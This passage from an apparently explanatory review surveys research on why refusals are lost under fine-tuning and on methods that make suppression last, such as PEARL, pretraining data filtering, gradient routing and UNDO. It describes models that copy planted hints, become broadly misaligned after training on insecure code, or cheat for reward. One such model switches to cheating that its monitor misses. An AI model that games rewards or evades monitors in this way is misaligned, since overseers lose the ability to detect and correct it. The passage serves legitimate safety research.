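Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests. The first term is −0.95 if every refusal starts with the same word, but only −0.095 if refusals are spread evenly over ten opening words. Refusals that the model learned from repetitive data should therefore be easier to lose. In a mostly misaligned model, the second term is larger, so the rebound makes aligned answers more likely instead.

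Experiments supported both predictions. The researchers trained models on safety data ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in many styles. Starting from the same safety rate, models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training used only harmless Alpaca examples. Models with emergent misalignment also returned to normal after a few steps of training on good answers. Both reversals were rapid, however long the original training had lasted.

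The recovery tests by Guo and colleagues lacked a comparison that Huang and colleagues made in another experiment. They trained models on a behavior for different lengths of time, reversed it until all the models scored about the same as before training, and then trained them on the behavior again. Models that had originally trained longer relearned it faster. The original training must therefore have left traces that the scores did not capture, and elasticity alone doesn't explain those traces. Models also relearned emergent misalignment faster after more original training, so a model that developers have repaired may pick up the fault more easily than one that never had it.

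### Comparing the explanations

Many researchers have blamed gradient conflict, in which learning from certain harmless examples directly weakens refusals. But a few unusually conflicting examples can't be the main cause, because even the least conflicting ones led to at least 52% unsafe answers in every copy of Llama that Guo and colleagues tested. They report that the most conflicting, least conflicting and random examples all do comparable damage, but their detailed results compare only the last two and show that conflict does affect the severity. In the Llama copy trained on 256 safety examples, one way of picking the least conflicting examples led to 54.2% unsafe answers, compared with 83.0% for random ones.

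The researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with refusals, but they compared them only with other Alpaca examples, and did so before training. The chosen examples may still have conflicted slightly with refusals, or may have begun to do so as the weights changed. Springer and colleagues' theory predicts such a delayed conflict, so these results don't count against it.

That theory is harder to reconcile with the finding that safety training makes a model flatter. Both groups found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, but concentration depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. The theory also requires the largest eigenvalues to be large in absolute terms. If safety training makes them a hundred times smaller, the same movement along those directions should do about a hundredth of the harm.

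A model's refusal rate can stay nearly flat at first and then collapse even if the log-odds of refusing fall steadily, so a sudden collapse doesn't by itself support a fourth-power law. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a harmful request start at 6, where the model refuses 99.8% of the time. At log-odds of 4, it still refuses 98% of the time, so a developer would notice little change. At 0 it refuses half the time, and at −2 only 12%. If p is the refusal rate, a small change in the log-odds changes p in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is about 100 times larger at even odds than at the start. Bach and colleagues cite related evidence that safety remains stable under small weight changes and then collapses at a sharp boundary.

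The contrast between fragile refusals and robust general abilities also depends partly on the training settings. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate for the harmless training than for the safety training before it. When they trained LoRA adapters on the same 100 examples instead, unsafe answers stayed below 5% on Qwen and below 25% on Llama, and exam scores barely fell. After 5,000 examples, unsafe answers rose to between 9% and 59%, so the adapters delayed the damage but didn't prevent it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning at a high learning rate also greatly reduced general helpfulness.

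The form of the test may also explain some of the difference between refusals and the science and exam questions, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Refusals are written, while the science and exam questions are multiple-choice, and Joshi and colleagues found more forgetting in written answers than in multiple-choice ones. But Guo and colleagues also tested written answers to questions about news articles, and those scores fell only from 46.2 to 39.8 on Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 on Qwen.

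The evidence best fits the explanation that refusals depend on a shift in how the model begins its answers, and that many kinds of update can reverse this shift if they are large enough. Curvature may add to the damage, but no experiment has yet shown this. Elasticity describes the direction of the change fairly well, but not the traces that remain.

### Measurements that would decide

Researchers could test the curvature account by recording the log-odds of refusal after every step of harmless training at a low learning rate. The log-odds should fall in proportion to the number of steps if the training conflicts with refusals from the start, and in proportion to the square of that number if curvature causes the conflict. The refusal rate is less useful because it hardly changes until the log-odds have fallen a long way.

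They could also directly measure how the gradient turns. Springer and colleagues consider a full analysis of the curvature too computationally demanding, but H × g can be estimated from the gradients at two nearby points. Its inner product with the gradient for refusals would show whether training is about to start weakening refusals, without having to find every sensitive direction.

To settle whether safety-trained models are flat, researchers would need to measure the Fisher information on harmful prompts outside the safety training data, using answers sampled from the model instead of fixed refusals. If the sharpness near the output rose before refusals became less likely, it could be a cause of the collapse. If the two changed together, the sharpness might only be another sign of the collapse.

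Testing for elasticity, that is, whether models tend to return to their pretraining behavior, requires a different experiment. It would compare two models that refuse equally often but differ in whether their pretraining data contained many refusals. If elasticity is real, fine-tuning on harmless data should weaken refusals much less in the model pretrained on many refusals.

Finally, researchers could test refusals and science knowledge in the same format, as Joshi and colleagues suggest for other abilities. A model could write out its science answers and choose between a refusal and a compliant reply in a multiple-choice question. If it still chose the refusal after it had stopped writing refusals, the harmless training would have changed how it begins its answers more than its ability to recognize a harmful request.

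## Methods that make suppression last

There are two main ways to keep a suppressed behavior from coming back. One is to train the model in more of the situations where the behavior might restart, which suits behaviors such as hint-copying. The other is to produce final weights that never learned the unwanted material. This suits dangerous knowledge, but it usually means training a model from scratch.

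### A narrow fault and a broad one

He and colleagues compared suppression methods on two model organisms, one that copies hints and one that misbehaves broadly after training on insecure code. They built the hint-copying model from 2,000 exam questions with reasoning written by GPT-5. Four out of five questions had a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as an expert's claim, a piece of grading code, a metadata entry or a system note. The researchers inserted remarks about following the hint into the middle of otherwise sound reasoning.

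They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B on this data. On questions the models answered correctly without a hint, the rate of copying hints rose from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS and from 19.8% to 71.9% in Qwen. Because the original models already copied some hints, a successful repair can leave a model copying less than it did before this training.

The researchers could repair hint-copying with honest answers to hinted questions, but the broadly misaligned model has no trigger to build such examples around. A GPT-OSS version of this model gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time when asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each. To repair it, the researchers used 500 general questions, such as how to report tax fraud, with safe and helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

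### Practicing recovery from bad answers

As in refusal training, ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little practice at recovering from a bad start once most of its answers are good. He and colleagues' method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), makes the model practice from such starts:

1. The faulty model writes 50 answers to each training question, and the researchers keep the bad ones.
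2. The model can first go through a short warm-up of supervised fine-tuning on good answers.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each question from a blank start and from two bad answers, each cut off at a random point. It writes several continuations from each start. Only the new text counts toward the reward and the weight update.

PEARL scores each continuation against the others from the same start:

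advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers from scratch and all are correct. Each earns +1, so there is no difference in reward to learn from, and PEARL discards the group. Now suppose the model writes four continuations of an answer that has already begun to follow the hint. One recovers and earns +1, while three copy the hint and earn −1. The average reward is −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so the recovery has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. The model still learns from this question even though its answers from scratch are correct.

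As a supervised comparison, the researchers adapted the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues had used for refusals. They cut off the same bad answers, added a fixed sentence that changes course, and trained the model on a good ending. This tests whether exposure to bad starts is enough or whether the model has to generate its own recoveries.

### Results for hint-copying

The table gives each suppression method's results in percent, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is measured on questions without hints. The retraining column shows copying after further training on the 2,000 examples that had created the fault.

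| | GPT-OSS accuracy | GPT-OSS copying | GPT-OSS copying, retrained | Qwen accuracy | Qwen copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5 | 26.1 | | 53.8 | 19.8 |
| Hint-copying model | 45.5 | 70.3 | | 46.8 | 71.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.2 | 5.9 | 35.5 | 47.4 | 3.9 |
| Supervised recovery | 56.8 | 8.4 | 35.4 | 47.0 | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8 | 44.7 | | 39.5 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | 56.1 | 6.6 | 36.3 | 25.1 | 74.8 |
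| GRPO after warm-up | 56.0 | 7.2 | | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 | 2.0 | 21.8 | 49.7 | 1.6 |

On GPT-OSS, PEARL had the lowest copying rate before and after retraining. The initial gap is small in absolute terms. On the 200-question test, the PEARL model copied about two hints per run, and the model from supervised fine-tuning copied about seven. The gap after retraining is more convincing. Supervised recovery did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so showing the model bad starts wasn't enough.

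Some of PEARL's lead over GRPO may have causes other than the bad starts. GRPO gave a penalty of −0.2 to wrong answers that didn't follow the hint, while PEARL ignored them. In a group where every other answer copies the hint, GRPO's rule reinforces a random wrong answer because it scores higher than the rest. GRPO also did better with larger groups. When it generated eight answers per question instead of four, copying after retraining was well below the 36.3% in the table, though still over 20%.

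GRPO failed completely on Qwen. The faulty Qwen model answered only 9.7% of hinted questions correctly, so if all questions were equally hard, about two thirds of its groups of four answers would contain no correct answer to reinforce. The warm-up, which PEARL did not need, prevented this collapse but left GRPO's accuracy well below that of supervised fine-tuning.

PEARL did not last longest in every test. After 500 examples of renewed bad training, Qwen's copying rate was about 7.5% with both PEARL and supervised fine-tuning, but after 2,000 it was clearly lower with supervised fine-tuning. He and colleagues suggest that examples aimed directly at the hint are especially effective for such a narrow fault.

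Further training on 6,000 math and coding problems unrelated to hints roughly doubled copying in the repaired GPT-OSS models, whatever the repair method. The rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% with supervised fine-tuning, from 6.6% to 12.4% with GRPO and from 2.0% to 4.1% with PEARL, so PEARL's advantage in this test came mostly from its lower starting point. On Qwen, all three methods ended between 4.0% and 5.2%. Copying in the collapsed GRPO model fell from 74.8% to 5.2%, so practice at reasoning can also suppress copying.

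A model might give the right final answer while its reasoning still follows the hint. In a small check on 30 questions, the reasoning followed the hint in 33% of the faulty model's correct answers. After suppression, this share was at most 7% with every method and about zero with PEARL.

### Results for broad misalignment

PEARL's advantage was larger on the broadly misaligned model. The researchers retrained each repaired GPT-OSS model on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code, or three passes through the original 6,000. They also trained the original model on the same code. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

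| | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Supervised recovery | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.4 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| GRPO after warm-up | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL after warm-up | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The PEARL model became misaligned far more slowly than a model that had never had the fault. If PEARL had merely erased the earlier training, the two models should have behaved alike. PEARL seems instead to have trained the model to resist broad misalignment. The test questions don't show whether the retrained model also resisted learning to write insecure code, the narrow behavior in the training examples.

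Much of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning comes from reinforcement learning itself. The warm-up, which GRPO had needed on Qwen, made both GRPO and PEARL worse here. Without it, GRPO with 24 answers per question gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time after 18,000 examples, about the same as PEARL with a warm-up. PEARL without a warm-up generated the same number of answers and ended at 0.12%, so bad starts add some durability of their own.

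GPT-4o-mini provided the reward in training and also scored the test answers, so the model could have learned to get good scores from that particular judge. The researchers checked this with other judges. A large Qwen model judged 0.5% of the PEARL model's answers harmful after 18,000 examples, compared with 13.3% after supervised fine-tuning. On 48 new questions scored by GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 2.0% and 10.4%.

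Training on the 6,000 harmless math and coding problems did not bring the misalignment back. Afterward, the misalignment rate was 0.12% with PEARL, and it fell from 3.6% to 0.9% with supervised fine-tuning. PEARL also preserved exam performance fairly well. The model trained with it answered 53.3% of questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for the original model.

PEARL takes more compute than the other methods. It generates up to three times as many answers as GRPO during training, in addition to the 50 per question collected beforehand. It also needs a reliable way to recognize bad answers, which may not exist for subtle faults. And because all the bad starts come from one faulty model, training covers only the mistakes that model makes.

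### Filtering the pretraining data

PEARL trains a model to behave differently, which doesn't establish whether an unwanted ability is gone. For knowledge that someone might deliberately recover, adding protection after training has had mixed results. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on forgetting. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that the method's benefits were inconsistent and that it often reduced general performance. Lee and colleagues also found that the protection it gave weakened considerably under stronger relearning.

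A more direct solution is to remove the relevant text before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then searched the pretraining data for those terms. They kept every document with fewer than two of the terms, which was over 90% of the total. A small classifier could then review the rest and remove those that seemed hazardous. One version skipped this review and removed all the remaining documents, about 8% of the total.

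The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Without answer options to choose from, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology. Their scores on other subjects did not drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, but it has to happen before pretraining, so someone with a finished model would have to repeat the whole training run.

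The researchers tested relearning by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted relearning, while earlier protections added after training had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the hazardous knowledge either. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains adapters to scramble the activations produced by harmful text.

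This resistance has limits. The relearning data amounted to only about 0.06% of the pretraining tokens, and anyone able to run 10,000 steps could probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be harder to obtain than compute, since producing the WMDP texts and questions cost more than $200,000.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a paper abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models used it successfully. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract. A filtered model's ability to use supplied information can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give the model access to a database of sensitive information only for trusted users.

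A filter that has to catch almost all hazardous documents will also remove a good deal of legitimate biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the biology classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduce this loss by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. The model is either given the medical tokens but not trained to predict them, or given blank markers in their place. When medical knowledge was reduced by the same amount, this preserved more knowledge of biology than removing whole documents.

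The effect of filtering medical text from the training data grew with model size. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The model with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams and was ten times as resistant to relearning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. It also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model, so a model doesn't seem to need knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it.

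Filtering works less well for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from earlier work that were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise without specific knowledge. Hint-copying would be even harder to filter out, because it depends on the general ability to use information in a prompt.

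### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter has to decide about each document, and its mistakes go straight into the model. Shilov and colleagues instead let the model train on everything but direct the unwanted knowledge into weights that they later delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, resembles the way Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from other subjects. It treats three kinds of text differently:

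- Text labeled as biology passes through the whole network, but updates only the weights reserved for biology.
- Text confidently labeled as something else passes through the network with the biology weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- All other text updates every weight as usual.

After training, the researchers permanently set the biology weights to zero. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, these weights made up one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other hidden units in each layer.

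The method tolerates missed labels because the biology weights gradually specialize in biology. When an unlabeled biology article appears, most of the update goes to those weights anyway. The researchers tested this on a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. If they had instead filtered out the labeled Spanish, the model would still have learned from all 144 million unlabeled tokens. The share that leaked into the remaining weights fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

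To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The model that had biology suppressed with RMU needed 50 steps. The model with deleted weights needed 350, the same as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. A model trained with only the biology articles removed needed 325.

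A second comparison used filtered models whose training was stopped early, so that all the models were equally good at general text. The model with deleted weights took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained without biology articles, but it improved faster at first, so some of the removed knowledge may still have been easier to recover.

On general subjects, the finished model performed like an ordinary one trained with 5% less computation. On medicine, chemistry and environmental subjects, it performed like one trained with 38% less. On these related subjects, filtering out only biology articles was equivalent to a 7% reduction in computation, and filtering out all four categories was equivalent to a 67% reduction. The filtered models improved on general subjects because more of their training was on other text.

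One training run could in principle produce a full model for vetted users and a restricted one for everyone else. The standard version is poorly suited to this because it learns biology inefficiently even before deletion. A version with looser separation performed as well on biology before deletion as an ordinary model trained with 30% less computation, and after deletion as well as one trained with 88% less. All these models were tiny, and the tests measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks.

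In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use gradient routing to stop models from learning to cheat for reward. They add two adapters to the model and use a monitor to flag cheating. They let flagged answers update only one adapter, which they delete after training. They also train the other adapter by itself on related tasks where cheating is impossible.

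One test used arithmetic puzzles and a version of Qwen3-8B, with a monitor that recognized only one kind of cheating. Simply penalizing flagged answers led the model to switch to a kind the monitor missed, which it used about 26% of the time. With the removable adapter, all kinds of cheating fell to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles solved rose about 16 percentage points from its level before training. The monitor's verdict never affected the reward, so hiding cheating from the monitor earned no extra reward. This method suits behavior that emerges during a training run, not a fault already present in the original weights.

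### Distilling a suppressed model into new weights

A developer who already has a finished model can transfer its wanted abilities to a new model. Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialized model to copy an English-only model, and the new model was slow to learn Korean. Developers would not have such a perfect teacher in practice, so the researchers also tried teachers produced by ordinary unlearning.

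One method first suppresses the target in a trained model, then uses distillation, which trains a new model from random weights to match the suppressed model's probabilities on general training data. The new model learns from the suppressed model's outputs but doesn't copy the traces of the target hidden in its weights. In some cases, the new model relearned the target almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

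The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, a method that spreads probability evenly over possible outputs reduced accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction was 80%. With RMU, accuracy was 6.8% on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction. Distillation made the RMU model more resistant to relearning, but less so than the others.

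Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them through distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random weights

The constant α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a suppressed weight of 0.5 and a random value of 0.2 give a starting weight of 0.212. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the old weights, and β usually made little difference. A higher α made relearning slower but required more distillation. For Korean, even α = 0.2 noticeably helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

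At its strongest setting, UNDO produced models that resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the developer has to identify the target only for the first step, unlearning. Developers who already plan to distill a large model into a smaller one could use UNDO with little extra computation.

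These results come from models with 100 to 300 million parameters. In a test on hazardous knowledge with Gemma-2-2B, UNDO also slowed relearning, but it lowered general exam scores by 4.88% on average. Other methods balanced durability and general performance about as well. Lee and colleagues think the model needed more distillation, since they used an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

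### Comparing the methods

The table below combines results from different experiments, so the numbers are comparable only between methods with the same target. Percentages for hint-copying and broad misalignment are how often GPT-OSS-20B showed the bad behavior.

| Method and target | Suppression | Durability | Preserved capability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, hint-copying | 5.9% | 35.5% after 2,000 bad examples | 57.2% on exam questions (original: 57.5%) | Low, but needs good answers |
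| Gradient ascent, hint-copying | 44.7% | | 56.8% | Low |
| GRPO, hint-copying | 6.6% | 36.3% after 2,000 bad examples | 56.1% | Four answers per question |
| PEARL, hint-copying | 2.0% | 21.8% after 2,000 bad examples | 58.7% | Up to three times as many answers as GRPO |
| Supervised fine-tuning, broad misalignment | 3.8% | 14.8% after 18,000 bad examples | | Low, but needs good answers |
| PEARL, broad misalignment | 1.0% | 1.7% after 18,000 bad examples | 53.3% on exam questions (original: 55.2%) | Up to three times as many answers as GRPO |
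| Document filtering, hazardous biology | Chance level without answer options | Resisted 10,000 steps of relearning | No loss found outside biology | Under 1% of training computation, plus pretraining from scratch |
| Token filtering, medicine | Near chance on two medical exams | Ten times as resistant as an unlearning method | No noticeable loss | Labeling tokens, plus pretraining from scratch |
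| Removable weights, biology | Like training with 99% less computation | 350 steps to relearn (RMU: 50) | Like training with 5% less computation on general subjects, 38% less on related ones | Pretraining from scratch |
| Removable adapter, cheating for reward | Nearly zero | | 16 points more puzzles solved than before training | A monitor and extra training tasks |
| UNDO, Korean and arithmetic | Close to the suppressed teacher | Like retraining on filtered data at the strongest setting | About 95% of the teacher's performance | 60 to 80% of retraining |
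| UNDO, hazardous knowledge | | Slower relearning than with unlearning alone | Exam scores 4.88% lower | Distillation on 0.015% of the original amount of data |
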